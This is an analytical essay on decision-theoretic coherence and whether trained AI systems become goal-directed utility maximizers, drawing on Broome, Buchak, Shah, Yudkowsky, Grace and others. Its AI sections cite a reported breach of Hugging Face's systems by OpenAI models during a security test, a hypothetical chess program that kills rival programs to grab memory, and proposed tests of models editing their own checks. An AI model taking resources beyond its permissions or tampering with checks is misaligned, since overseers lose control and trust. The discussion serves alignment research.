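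Pettit's proposal handles Maurice well, since we do cite cowardice when we explain people's behavior. The case of Herb is less clear. "Being up against Volkswagen" is a property of the Fiat option, and he reacts to it strongly. His reaction might be baffling by the standards of folk psychology, but if those standards have to include whatever moves him, they have to include this property too. The proposal therefore makes decision theory depend on folk psychology without clearly excluding Herb. Filipović does not consider it as a theory of how people ought to choose, because Pettit himself regarded the resulting theory as non-practical. Mamou finds the appeal to folk psychology unsupported.

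Mamou's own answer is that Broome blames decision theory for something outside its scope. Anyone who writes down a decision problem implicitly claims that the description includes everything the decision-maker cares about. A textbook problem about betting on the color of a ball lists only sums of money as outcomes, which is legitimate if the bettor cares only about money. If the bettor also enjoys looking at red balls, the color belongs in the outcomes too. Maurice may claim that three outcomes capture everything he cares about, or that four do, but he can't claim both. His preferences are intransitive and therefore irrational if there are three outcomes, but fine if there are four. Transitivity isn't empty in either case, because it applies to a description that someone has already settled on.

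Mamou hopes philosophers will develop a separate theory of representation to determine which description is correct. He wants it kept separate so that we can distinguish bad decisions from bad descriptions. He gives the example of an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Most people prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. But when the certain option is described as 400 people dying, most prefer a one-third chance that nobody dies. Calling this inconsistent assumes that "200 saved" and "400 dead" are the same outcome to the people choosing. If we could change the description whenever someone seemed to make a mistake, we would never find any mistakes.

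One might hope to avoid the question by using Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, which gives the same recommendation however finely we divide up the possibilities. In Jeffrey's theory, the value of staying home is an average of the values of its two kinds, weighted by their probabilities:

V(home) = P(cowardly, given home) × V(home and cowardly) + P(not cowardly, given home) × V(home and not cowardly).

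Suppose that staying home without cowardice is worth 10 to Maurice, Rome 6, mountaineering 4, and staying home with cowardice 0. If both kinds of staying home are equally likely, staying home is worth 5 on average, between Rome and mountaineering. But Maurice never faces an option with that average value, because staying home is worth 10 when the alternative is Rome and 0 when it is mountaineering. Mamou concludes that we still need to know which features belong in the options.

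Herb can use Mamou's answer too. He cares a great deal about which stocks appear together, so a description that includes everything he cares about has to include the pairings, and then his preferences are transitive. They would be intransitive only under a theory of representation that excludes something that matters to him, and Broome said a Humean can't exclude such things. Mamou acknowledges that Broome's argument might succeed against such a theory. He has shown that transitivity rules out some preferences once we fix the description, but Broome was asking what fixes it.

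Fumagalli (2020), in *On the Individuation of Choice Options*, considers the worry that redescription makes decision theory trivial, along with worries that it might make the theory unfalsifiable, demand too much of the theorists who have to describe people's options, and undermine the theory's internal coherence. Unfalsifiability matters most to economists and psychologists who use the theory to predict behavior, because a theory that can fit any choice after the fact doesn't predict what people will choose. Filipović sees little difference between Fumagalli's answers to the trivialization challenge and those of Broome or Mamou, at least where the theory is meant to tell people how to choose. If he is right, Fumagalli's answers have the same drawbacks as theirs.

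### Leaving the outcomes coarse

Filipović thinks that every attempt to limit redescription faces the same dilemma. If the person's own interests determine which features count, the limit excludes almost nothing, since the person has already used those interests to rank the options. Anyone who ranks the same stock high in one pairing and low in another sees some difference between the two cases, and that difference is enough to split the outcome in two. If something else determines which features count, we need a further theory of which of the person's concerns to ignore.

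Filipović proposes to stop redescribing outcomes. Outcomes would be things that a person can choose, trade and end up with regardless of what else was on offer, such as staying home, going to Rome or going mountaineering. They could still include some history. A stolen $100 is a different outcome from a $100 gift, because it remains stolen whatever the alternatives were. But "home after refusing the mountains" would no longer be an outcome. Maurice's preferences are then intransitive, and Filipović accepts that they are rational anyway. He gives up the idea that transitivity is a universal requirement and holds that it applies only in some domains.

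One reason for using coarse outcomes is that money pumps work with them. Suppose Maurice is booked to go mountaineering. He pays a little to switch to Rome, then a little more to stay home, which isn't cowardly because mountaineering is not on offer at that point. When he is then offered the mountaineering trip again, refusing would be cowardly, so he pays a third time and is back where he began. He has lost money even though his four-outcome ranking is transitive. Broome replies that this is like stealing Maurice's shirt and selling it back to him, because the last offer turned his comfortable evening at home into a cowardly one, so he lost something before he paid. Filipović answers that the trader used only Maurice's preferences, without trickery or special knowledge, and that money-pump arguments are meant to protect people from this kind of trade.

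They agree about what happened to Maurice but disagree about whether the last offer took something from him. That depends on whether staying home counts as a different outcome when it is cowardly, so the money pump can't settle how finely to describe outcomes. Filipović similarly concludes that a money-pump argument for transitivity assumes the coarse description, under which many reasonable people violate the axiom.

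He also doubts that such people are in much danger. He cites a review of more than 100 studies of people who violated the axioms, which found no evidence that anyone had money-pumped them. And a person with circular preferences can avoid trading endlessly by taking the first acceptable option. If all three holidays are acceptable to Maurice, he takes the first one offered and stops. Drawing on the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, Filipović suggests judging rules of choice by how well they perform in a given environment.

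He calls this a brief draft and leaves it to later work to say which rules suit which environments, so it is hard to say yet what the proposal implies about Herb. He would count as irrational if transitivity applies to choosing stocks for their return, as it presumably should. But the proposal then needs a reason why transitivity applies there and not to choosing holidays. The reason will probably be that a stock's return doesn't depend on what else was on offer, while the shame of staying home does. That is close to Broome's view of which differences justify a preference. Filipović therefore seems to need the substantive judgment he kept out of the description of outcomes to draw the boundaries between domains.

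### Whether a risk-averse person maximizes expected utility

A similar dispute concerns risk. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak defends a rival to expected utility theory that she developed in an earlier book. Briggs (2015), reviewing that book in *Risk and Rationality*, notes that Buchak offers the theory as an account of ideal rationality, not a description of how people choose.

Buchak's rule starts with the utility of an option's worst result and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. Her character Rhoda uses r(p) = p², which gives less weight to improvements that aren't certain. A coin toss between 0 and 100 units of utility is worth 0 + (1/2)² × 100 = 25 to Rhoda, and 50 to Eulalie, who maximizes expected utility.

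If that were the only choice, we could represent Rhoda by giving her different utilities. But her rule also allows the preferences in Allais's original example. Many people prefer a million dollars for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. These preferences violate independence, so no utility function fits them. If Rhoda's utilities are 0 for nothing, 1 for one million and 2 for five million, she values the sure million at 1 and the first gamble at 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901. She values the 10% chance of five million at 0.1² × 2 = 0.02 and the 11% chance of one million at 0.11² = 0.0121.

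Pettigrew (2015), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that expected utility theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can. He wants it to because he thinks the value someone assigns to an option is an estimate of how good the option will turn out to be, and Buchak's theory can produce worse estimates. Suppose Eulalie follows expected utility theory and Rhoda follows Buchak's. Each evaluates a bet on heads, a bet on tails, and a sure 50, where a winning bet is worth 100 and a losing bet is worth 0. Eulalie assigns 50 to all three options, while Rhoda assigns 25 to each bet and 50 to the sure thing. However the coin lands, Eulalie's squared errors add up to 5,000 and Rhoda's to 6,250. Buchak accepts this as a disadvantage of her theory, but she thinks people need a decision theory to rank their options, not to estimate their actual value.

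Pettigrew's method, which he set out in the blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014), is to attach utilities to a result together with the act that produced it. Winning 100 on a coin toss is then a different outcome from receiving 100 for certain. To get its utility, multiply the utility of the sure 100 by

(r(chance of doing at least this well) − r(chance of doing better)) / (chance of exactly this result).

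For the winning toss this is (0.25 − 0)/0.5 = 0.5, so the 100 counts as only 50. Losing still counts as 0, so the expected utility of the toss is 25, which matches Rhoda's figure. Pettigrew finds it natural that a cautious person would value a prize less when they were lucky to get it. He compares this to Bernard Williams's point that a person may reasonably regard a death they cause as worse than the same death caused by someone else.

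Buchak had argued that any such redescription would fail in one of two ways. If the utilities of the new outcomes are unconstrained, the emptiness problem returns. Each outcome belongs to a single act, so we can fit any ranking of the acts with any probabilities, and we can't use one choice to predict the next. But the rules she had considered for constraining the utilities gave different answers depending on which of two equally good results of an act she listed first. Pettigrew's rule avoids both problems by treating equally good results as one, and Buchak grants that it works.

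Her remaining objection is that his utilities don't correspond to anything. She considers an act with three possible results and computes what Pettigrew's rule gives for Rhoda. She then subtracts 3 from each of the original utilities, which should make no difference because the zero point of a utility function is arbitrary.

| | Worst result | Middle result | Best result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
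| Probability | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Original utility | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Utility under Pettigrew's rule | 5.1 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| Original utility minus 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Utility under Pettigrew's rule | 0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

At first the best result gets the lowest utility of the three, but after the subtraction it ranks above the worst result. Both sets of numbers represent the same preferences between acts, so if there is a fact about which of these outcomes Rhoda prefers, we can't learn it from the numbers. Buchak calls them a muddle of two attitudes that her own theory keeps separate: how much Rhoda values a result and how she feels about risk.

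The two theories therefore permit the same preferences between acts. Pettigrew's theorem applies to people who satisfy Buchak's axioms, and his version would be empty without those axioms. He keeps the rule of maximizing expected utility, but his utilities are hard to interpret. Buchak gives up the rule and keeps utilities that are easy to interpret. Maurice's preferences are still circular in both versions. Pettigrew's outcomes record which act led to a result but not which alternatives the person refused, so staying home has the same value whether Maurice turned down Rome or the mountains.

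## The case that training and selection produce preferences over outcomes

Broome could stop people from splitting outcomes at will only by adding a theory of which differences matter, and philosophers disagree about where that theory should come from. For a machine that people train, an obvious source is the score that training gives its behavior. Two histories with the same score count as equally good, even if the machine would rank one above the other. Several writers on AI safety argue that this makes Dewey's proof irrelevant in practice. They accept that every policy fits some utility function, but heavy training produces only some policies, and they expect these to look like those of an agent that cares about outcomes.

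### What an optimizer removes

Yudkowsky's slogan is that sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent. An optimizer here is any process, such as natural selection or the training of a neural network, that keeps or strengthens whatever does better by some measure. If incoherent behavior leads to a clear loss by that measure, the optimizer will tend to remove it.

Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, strongly enough to pay a penny for each swap. It starts with an apple and ten cents, trades for a cherry, then a banana, then an apple, and ends with an apple and seven cents. Its makers train it with reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives a score, and is adjusted slightly to make higher-scoring behavior more frequent. If the score depends on the fruit and money the agent has at the end, refusing all three trades scores higher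 than making them. Over many rounds, the agent should stop trading in a circle, even if its makers don't know the axioms.

In the pizza money pump, the diner loses a penny by the diner's own standards, whereas here the training process's standards define the loss. Anyone can use Dewey's function to describe both the diner and the fruit trader as maximizing utility. But the training process doesn't use that function and makes the fruit trader's trades less frequent anyway, so a preference over histories doesn't protect an agent from an optimizer that scores something else.

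For the same reason, the optimizer removes only waste that lowers the score. If each trade takes a few seconds instead of costing a penny, and time doesn't affect the score, the optimizer puts no pressure on the agent to stop trading in circles.

Yudkowsky limited the slogan to highly optimized agents. He wrote that a machine could be cognitively powerful without being highly optimized if people ran a fixed set of algorithms with enormous computing power and kept the machine from improving itself or building other agents. Such a machine might not look coherent to us. He put the probability at 75% that any agent powerful enough to matter for humanity's survival will have undergone strong and general optimization. This estimate doesn't cover what the agent would be optimized for.

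Shah concluded that he didn't know what "optimized" was supposed to mean in the condition. On his first reading he would have put the probability above 95%, because nobody is going to find a powerful agent by chance. But then Yudkowsky's exception looked to him like an example of the rule, since known algorithms are already highly optimized. Dijkstra's algorithm, for example, finds the shortest route through a network very efficiently. The word "general" may separate the two cases. People have optimized Dijkstra's algorithm for one narrow task, which puts no pressure on how a machine trades off money against time or apples against cherries.

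In February 2019, the AI researcher Richard Ngo found a gap between the argument and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. The axioms apply to an agent's preferences at a single moment, between lotteries with known probabilities, and the agent never faces most of those choices. Yudkowsky's slogan is about the observed behavior over time of an agent that has to estimate probabilities itself. Connecting the two requires a definition of coherence for observed behavior. If the definition lets the agent rank whole histories, every sequence of actions is coherent and the slogan is trivially true. Ngo knew of no compelling argument that advanced AI would be coherent in a more demanding sense.

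### Histories that no optimizer would tell apart

In reply to Ngo, the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed a more demanding sense, in which each outcome is a group of possible histories. Two histories belong to the same group if no optimization process in our part of the universe is likely to distinguish between them in any way.

Suppose a robot twitches left or right once a second for ten seconds, following a list of random numbers. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences. Dewey's function gives a utility of 1 to the sequence that the robot performs and 0 to the other 1,023. But nobody who builds or selects robots is likely to care which sequence it was, so all 1,024 belong to the same group and must get the same utility. No utility function that meets this requirement can favor the robot's sequence over the others.

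Wei Dai's use of coarse outcomes resembles Broome's requirement that people be indifferent between outcomes when no difference between them could justify a preference. But Wei Dai needs only a guess about what optimizers do care about, which is easier to produce than the theory of what is worth caring about that Broome needed. Wei Dai also pointed out that coarse outcomes are at least not unusual in decision theory.

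Even with this grouping, our robot still counts as a utility maximizer. "Twitches for ten seconds" and "folds the laundry" are different outcomes, because people who build robots care about laundry. A utility function can rank the first above the second, and every robot that twitches, including ours, maximizes that function. To exclude our robot, we have to add that no optimizer would produce a robot that ranks twitching above laundry. That is very likely true, but it is a fact about optimizers and doesn't follow from the axioms. The groups also depend on which optimizers exist. A technician who tests motors by running them through a set sequence of movements would treat the 1,024 sequences as different outcomes.

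Ngo answered Wei Dai similarly. He thought that if we are going to rely on empirical facts about which goals to expect, coherence arguments don't help very much.

Wei Dai argued that Yudkowsky's slogan has a reasonable reading that survives Shah's criticism, but wasn't sure what larger conclusion it was meant to support. Shah guessed that it was about which safety methods could work. On this reading, if mathematics fixes everything about a superintelligent machine except its utility function, a method that leaves the utility function alone can't change the machine. Wei Dai objected that Yudkowsky had explicitly allowed for powerful agents that aren't highly optimized. This made Shah less confident, but he would still have bet at even odds that his guess was roughly right. He added that the belief was common enough among people who work on AI risk to be worth refuting, whether or not Yudkowsky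 held it.

### Pressure on an agent that already wants something

Grace objects to the form of Shah's argument. Shah showed that being an expected-utility maximizer doesn't logically exclude any behavior. But to predict what machines will do, we need to know whether coherence makes some behavior more likely, and it could change the odds a great deal without making any behavior impossible.

Her second objection is that an agent's behavior can look coherent when the agent isn't. She imagines an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It agrees to upgrade to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for fewer hours than the $5 membership offered, plus morning classes they can't attend. An outside observer could rationalize this by supposing that the program likes agreeing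 to things. But suppose it actually wants its owner to have a good membership and also wants to keep money, and it weighs these two aims differently from one offer to the next. Then it is giving up something it values for nothing, and it has a reason to change if it can notice this and is able to.

Skeptics may ask what it means for a program to have preferences apart from its behavior. Grace compares two parked cars with a couple in each. The first couple is enjoying the view, while the second is stuck because one wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars behave identically for now, but we expect the second to drive off once its couple agrees on where to go.

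Under this pressure, a machine could reform itself, its makers could reform it, or it could lose out to more coherent competitors. Grace concentrates on the first possibility and expects the others to work similarly. She thinks the result would usually be a less conflicted version of the original machine. An agent that will trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is likely to settle on about twelve. It is much less likely to develop a preference for one exact sequence of trades, or an unrelated desire. An agent that sometimes works for a result and sometimes against it achieves less of it, so the reformed agent will on average push harder in some direction. She therefore expects pressure toward coherence to push machines toward goal-directed behavior, and at least weakly toward danger.

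The redescriptions that protected Maurice from the charge of incoherence would also spare some agents from having to reform themselves. As Grace acknowledges, an agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and at ten on other days is perfectly coherent and has no internal reason to change. But its owner may have a reason to change it. If the owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and on Tuesday the agent buys one for the owner at $15, the two of them together could have done better. Pressure from an agent's makers can therefore change preferences that self-correction leaves alone, so it matters more than self-correction for answering the vacuity proof.

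Grace doesn't know how strong these forces are. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still choose inconsistently between Allais's gambles. She also leaves open whether an incoherent agent should, by its own values, want to become coherent. An agent that values the same thing differently from one moment to the next may also value becoming coherent differently, and at some moments count it as a loss. People do seem to become more consistent when they notice a conflict in what they want, but we can't assume that unfamiliar kinds of minds would do the same.

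Shah replied that Grace had misunderstood him, since he did not object to the argument for agents that already care about things. He denied that we can conclude from a machine's superintelligence and principles of rationality that it must care about something. He thought it plausible that a superintelligent expert system, a program built from rules that encode specialist knowledge, wouldn't care about anything, and he found it questionable at best whether GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cared about anything.

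Grace then distinguished agents that weakly have goals, meaning they have some sort of drive toward something at least sometimes, from agents that strongly have goals, meaning they pursue outcomes consistently and effectively. She suggested that coherence arguments can take an agent from weakly to strongly having goals, but that some other argument has to show that intelligent machines will weakly have goals in the first place. Shah agreed that this was basically right. They also agreed that the pressure toward coherence probably vanishes for agents with no goals, and that nobody knows how it varies between no goals and strong goals. It might be substantial as soon as an agent has any drive, or weak until the agent is already close to single-minded. Two weeks after Grace's post, the research group AI Impacts published a summary that describes a "non-zero pressure" toward coherence for agents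 that already have some minimal level of goal-directedness.

Ngo was less satisfied. He said Grace's claim was unclear to him rather than false, because nobody had explained what it means for a real agent, as opposed to one in a mathematical model, to maximize expected utility. He compared utility to the health points of a computer game character, who dies when they run out. Health points are clearly related to health, and one could prove theorems about them, but it doesn't follow that a real person has a certain number of them. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, replied that it would be a major advance to prove that the best way to decide which wounded patients to treat first involves a quantity like health points. Ngo agreed that such a number could help doctors make that decision. But he thought it would mislead anyone designing an artificial liver, who needs to know about cells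 and metabolic pathways, and that people who reason about AI design in terms of utilities are making the same mistake.

This is a problem for Grace's version, which depends on preferences inside the machine. In a footnote, she suggests that a preference might be a tendency to act in favor of certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, but Ngo points out that this again defines preferences by behavior. The fruit trader's training avoids the problem because the adjustments respond only to scored behavior. Nobody has to say what the trader prefers, but we then learn only how it behaves in training.

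### Tables too large to build

Another reply to Shah starts from the size of the tables that arbitrary policies need, which a commenter pointed out under *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. Even with one yes-or-no observation per step, there are 2³⁰⁰ possible observation sequences after 300 steps, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

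Any machine we can build must therefore treat many histories alike. The co-author saw this as a step toward caring about states of the world, because an agent that responds the same way to two different pasts acts as if only their common features matter. He also thought a capable agent with arbitrary exceptions in its thinking would be hard to build, such as one that acts as if it understands mathematics but believes 2 + 2 = 5. Shah replied that this example is about beliefs, and that we should expect a machine's beliefs to be logically consistent wherever the corresponding human beliefs are, which is quite different from expecting the machine to have a goal.

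The argument rules out Shah's third example, the agent with a random table, at least for any long life in a varied world, but it doesn't rule out the other two. "Always take the act that starts with A" and "move the motors according to the random number" are short rules that a simple chip could follow, and both treat nearly all histories alike. The argument would need to show that capable agents have simple utility functions, not merely simple policies. One participant in a related discussion made this claim in almost those words. When asked for an argument to support it, the participant wasn't sure there was one yet, and suggested that someone might build assumptions about simplicity into the coherence arguments.

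In December 2019, in the post that extended Shah's construction to every object in the universe, Ronny Fernandez defended a different link between utility and goals. He thought we should ask when it is a good idea to describe an object as a utility maximizer. If you want to predict a chess program's next move, asking what you would play if you wanted to win usually works better than working through its code by hand. Describing the twitching robot in terms of utility is a waste of effort. A short program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts the robot as well as a much longer one that models the whole world, works out the consequences of every possible twitch, and picks the one that scores 1. Fernandez compared the utility explanation to explaining an event by saying that the lady down the street is a witch and she did it.

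On his account, a system seems goal-directed to us when our best way to predict it is to model it as an expected-utility maximizer. We should generally expect the familiar dangerous behavior from such systems, because we predict them by imagining what we would do with the same aim, and we would often want to stay in operation and gain resources.

Shah thought this definition captured something about how people use the word "goal" but proved too much as an argument for danger. For many of his relatives, the best model of their laptops is that the laptops are pursuing some goal, yet they shouldn't worry that the laptops will take over. Fernandez replied that his definition was also meant to cover mice, which pursue goals without being dangerous, and that danger grows with how powerful an optimizer the system is according to our best model. That is a reasonable answer about mice, but the laptop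 example still shows that our best model can reflect our ignorance rather than anything about the machine, and we would be very ignorant about a superintelligent machine.

We can't tell from Fernandez's definition which machines will satisfy it. He expects most systems smarter than humans to be best modeled as expected-utility maximizers or something close, but he left the argument for another post. Shah considered Fernandez's post compatible with his own, because he wanted people to base their arguments about risk on goals rather than on utility maximization, and Fernandez had done so.

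### An argument in two parts

In the second half of 2026, the dispute resumed under Shah's original post. A commenter who appears to be Yudkowsky used the fruit trader to argue that Shah's objection had missed the point from the start. In almost any reinforcement learning that grades later outcomes, the commenter argued, paths that run in circles score badly. Natural selection has a similar effect, which is why animals mostly behave as though their desires had a ranking. One can describe an agent with an infinitely strong preference for histories that contain circular trades, but training would eliminate such a preference.

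The comment gave the example of OpenAI's models breaking into another company's systems, which Underhill (2026) reported in *OpenAI AI Models Breach Hugging Face During Security Test*. It argued that models with arbitrary preferences over histories would have been too incoherent to do this. That seems right, but an agent that cares about both outcomes and how it reaches them could also have done it. Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, criticizes the use of the incident to support the idea that different goals call for the same means. Arepo suspects that this idea is too unclear to have made any meaningful predictions about the real world.

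A reply, apparently by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, divided the argument into two parts:

1. Outcomes are what matters to the agent, for some reason that has to be filled in.
2. If outcomes are what matters to the agent, then a highly competent version of it will pursue the dangerous means.

On this reading, Shah's point is only that both parts are necessary. High competence alone doesn't lead to the second part's conclusion, because an agent can be perfectly competent at satisfying a strange desire, such as the desire never to plan and to act at random from moment to moment. The reply's author accepted that training can supply the first part. Developers already reward models for final answers that pass an automatic check, so the models may well come to care about final answers. The author also thought that, for many reasons, we should strongly expect future powerful AIs to care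 almost exclusively about outcomes. But there is no proof of this, and the author considered that gap important because people trying to make AI safe might be able to use it.

The reply also complained that Yudkowsky's earlier writings had tended to assume the first part without arguing for it. It is hard to tell whether this is fair. In *Foom and Doom 2: Technical alignment is hard*, Byrnes traced several of Yudkowsky's views to a belief that a superintelligence would care only about future outcomes. One reader objected that they couldn't find a place where Yudkowsky had said this, and thought he might accept a machine with mixed preferences.

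Another commenter argued that the title of Shah's post is false even if its content is fine, because current training approximately teaches models to maximize reward and Shah himself allows that reward maximizers are worrying. A defender of the title answered that coherence arguments usually assume that an agent does well by its own preferences, whatever they are. If we redefine "coherent" as "effective at bringing about future outcomes", we can derive goal-directed behavior, but mostly because we have put it in the definition. This seems right to me about the word, but whether the commenter is correct about training matters more than the title.

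### Whether selection for results makes an agent want them

Even if training rewards only results, the agent might not come to care about them. For example, a commenter on Shah's post observed that chess programs have become superhuman and found plans no person would find, yet none has been seen shutting down other programs on the computer to free up resources for itself. Another commenter described how a chess program might come to do this.

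The hypothetical program resembles AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself. It chooses moves by searching a tree of possible continuations, which it stores in memory. If the computer runs out of memory, the operating system may shut down another program to free some. The chess program then searches further, evaluates positions more accurately and wins more often. Training therefore strengthens whatever style of play led it to search so widely early in the game. The program would have learned to cause the shutdown of programs that compete with it for memory, without having any representation of them.

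Nobody had observed AlphaZero doing this, and the commenter admitted that it would depend on how the search works. But an evolved tic-tac-toe program had set a precedent by making the board so large that its opponents crashed. An optimizer that grades final results can produce behavior that serves those results in surprising ways, even though the agent has only habits. This distinction hardly matters to someone worried about damage to the computer, but it does matter for predicting what the program would do on a different machine, where the same habit might free no memory. There, a program with a preference for more memory would look for another way to get it, while this one would continue its wide searches.

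One way to try to fill the gap is to argue that useful work requires planning. A reviewer of Shah's post argued that protecting the world from dangerous AI would take very sophisticated long-term plans, and that the ability to make such plans is goal-directed almost by definition. Shah offered Google Maps as a counterexample, since it plans routes that lead to what the driver wants without trying to acquire anything. The reviewer answered that Google Maps works inside a model that people gave it, whereas a generally intelligent system has to build its own model of the world, and any good enough model implies that resources are useful. That claim about models is true, but it doesn't show that the system will try to acquire resources, just as my knowing that a bank vault would be useful to a burglar doesn't mean I want to open it.

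Byrnes's essay also describes what he calls the internal competition argument. On this argument, a machine that starts with some preferences about outcomes and some about how it acts will reflect on them and end up with preferences about outcomes alone, unless someone makes a remarkable technical advance. Years earlier, a commenter had similarly suggested to Shah that if part of a machine is goal-directed, that part will tend to remove the rest. Shah thought this seemed right but said that proving it would require an assumption about the other parts. An assumption is needed because a preference for honesty that works like a habit might give way to a part that makes plans, but if the machine also plans to stay honest, the two parts may be equally good at resisting removal.

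### What experiments on training could show

Both sides now accept that the proof is correct and that it doesn't make strange agents likely. Shah already thought that people would probably build goal-directed systems. He later wrote that he had come to take more seriously the possibility of reaching human-level AI just by scaling up reinforcement learning with neural networks, and that this made him expect goal-directed systems more, though he didn't think it clear that such training leads to them. Yudkowsky's defenders now argue from what training rewards, which is the kind of argument Shah had asked for. The two sides still disagree about how reliably training on final results produces agents that care only about final results.

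Experiments could test this directly by training copies of the same model in two ways, scoring one only on whether the final result passes a check and the other on each step. Both would then be put in situations where the practiced steps no longer lead to the result. If the first model finds new steps and the second repeats the old ones, training on results has produced something like a preference for the result. If both repeat the old steps, training on results has mostly produced habits, like those of the memory-hungry chess program.

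To test the internal competition argument, developers could first teach a model a rule about its own conduct, such as never editing the tests that check its work, and then train it heavily on final results in tasks where breaking the rule gains nothing. If the rule survives, mixed preferences are more stable than the argument predicts. If the rule weakens, but a control group trained just as long on something else keeps it, the argument gains support. If the rule weakened only in tasks where breaking it was rewarded, the result would be less informative, because ordinary reinforcement already explains that.

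An experimenter could also, in principle, measure the strength of Grace's force. They could record how inconsistently a model prices various goods, train it on tasks that involve only some of them, and check whether its prices for the others become more consistent too. An optimizer that only removes losses from its own score gains nothing by making prices consistent for goods it never scored. If those prices also became more consistent, the model would have gained more consistency than its training rewarded.

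## How the choice of outcomes decides what coherence forbids

Training pushes an agent to be consistent only about differences that affect its score. How much behavior this rules out depends on how finely we divide the outcomes, and in simple cases we can count the behaviors ruled out.

### Counting the patterns that transitivity allows

Suppose an agent chooses once between every pair of n outcomes and is never indifferent. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and two possible choices for each, so there are 2^(n(n−1)/2) possible patterns of choice. A pattern is transitive exactly when it follows from a ranking of the outcomes from best to worst, so there are n! = n × (n − 1) × ... × 1 transitive patterns.

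| Outcomes | Possible patterns | Transitive patterns | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 120 | about 12% |
| 10 | about 35 trillion | 3,628,800 | about one in ten million |

With three outcomes, two patterns fail, one for each direction in which the pizza diner could trade in a circle. With ten outcomes, a pattern picked at random almost certainly fails.

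If we now label each outcome with the alternative the agent refused, as Herb did with his stocks, the ten outcomes become ninety, none of them appears in more than one pair, and all 35 trillion patterns satisfy the axiom. The axiom therefore no longer helps us predict anything. Without the labels, an observer who had seen the nine choices between neighbors in the agent's ranking could work out the other 36, but with them, even seeing 44 choices doesn't help the observer predict the last one.

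### Leaving out the acts

The widest set of outcomes in this debate is the set of histories that include the agent's acts. Dewey's utility function over these histories can make any definite policy the best one. We can narrow the set by scoring only what the agent observes.

A drinks machine has buttons for tea, coffee and "surprise me", which pours one or the other at random. For a customer who observes only the cup, "surprise me" can tie for best but can't be the only best choice, like the walker's coin toss. If acts also count, "tea after pressing surprise me" is a separate outcome, and a utility function can rank it highest. Likewise, if only observations count and two buttons pour the same tea, Shah's agent that picks acts by their first letter has no reason to favor the button marked "A". This restriction disappears if each observation includes a record of the agent's last act, because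 scoring observations is then as permissive as scoring acts.

We can also assign utility to the sequence of world states instead of the agent's observations. Suppose a state consists only of a room's temperature, and the agent always switches the thermometer from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The observations change but the states don't, so no utility function over states gives the agent a reason to switch. Using states narrows the range of behavior that a utility function can give the agent a reason to choose, but only because the state leaves out the display. A state that described everything, including the agent's sensors and memory, would contain at least as much information as the observations.

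Coherence still rules out very little when outcomes are sequences of states. An agent can go in circles or choose its actions from a list of random numbers, and as long as its actions change the state, some utility function ranks the resulting sequence above all others.

### Adding up a reward for each step

Reinforcement learning usually narrows the objective much further. The standard model is a Markov decision process, in which the current state and the agent's act determine the probabilities of the next state. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and the agent maximizes the expected sum of these rewards, multiplying each by a discount factor once for every step of delay. The reward may depend on the current state and act but not on anything earlier.

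If rewards may depend on acts, Shah's step-by-step score still rationalizes any policy that picks a definite act in each state. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, therefore regard the question of what rewards can express as rather trivial if a task is just one such policy. Xu, Ngo and Soto (2024), in *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, found the same thing when they tried to define a coherent policy as one that is optimal for some reward function. So scoring each step separately still rules out none of these policies. It does rule out some tasks where the right act depends on the past or where there is more than one right way to behave.

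Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved this for three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, and a partial ranking of histories. For each kind, they found tasks that no reward function of this sort expresses. One of their examples has the same structure as the following diet. Someone wants to eat fish at one meal and meat at the other, in either order. The state includes which meal it is but not what the person had for lunch. Let B be the best possible total for the day. Both acceptable days must reach it:

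fish at lunch + meat at dinner = B
meat at lunch + fish at dinner = B

Adding these up and regrouping gives

(fish at lunch + fish at dinner) + (meat at lunch + meat at dinner) = 2B.

Neither total in parentheses can exceed B, so both must equal B. Any reward function that makes the two acceptable days best therefore makes fish twice and meat twice just as good as those days.

Another example is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Suppose the robot can start in any square. If going north and going east are both best in every square, then a robot that switches between them also does as well as possible.

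Abel and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that takes a small, fully known environment and a task and either finds a suitable reward function or shows that there is none. They ran it on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, mostly in environments with four states and three acts. In nearly every condition, some of the sets had no suitable reward function. The share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. This fits the diet example, where the two acceptable days have no meal in common.

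Ordinary caution is also hard to represent with rewards. Suppose an agent prefers a certain total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. A utility function over histories can represent this preference, for example by using the square root of the total. But Skalse and Abate proved that when the discount factor is at least 0.5, as it almost always is in practice, no new reward function can give every possible history a curved score like this. If a new reward function keeps the order of all histories, it can change only the unit and zero point of their scores. Intuitively, whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already collected, which the current state needn't include.

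Some instructions, such as "always be able to return to the start," can't be expressed as preferences even over whole histories, because a history includes what happened but not what could have happened. For any one environment, a reward function can capture this instruction by listing the states from which return is possible, but no single reward function works in every environment.

### A fifth axiom

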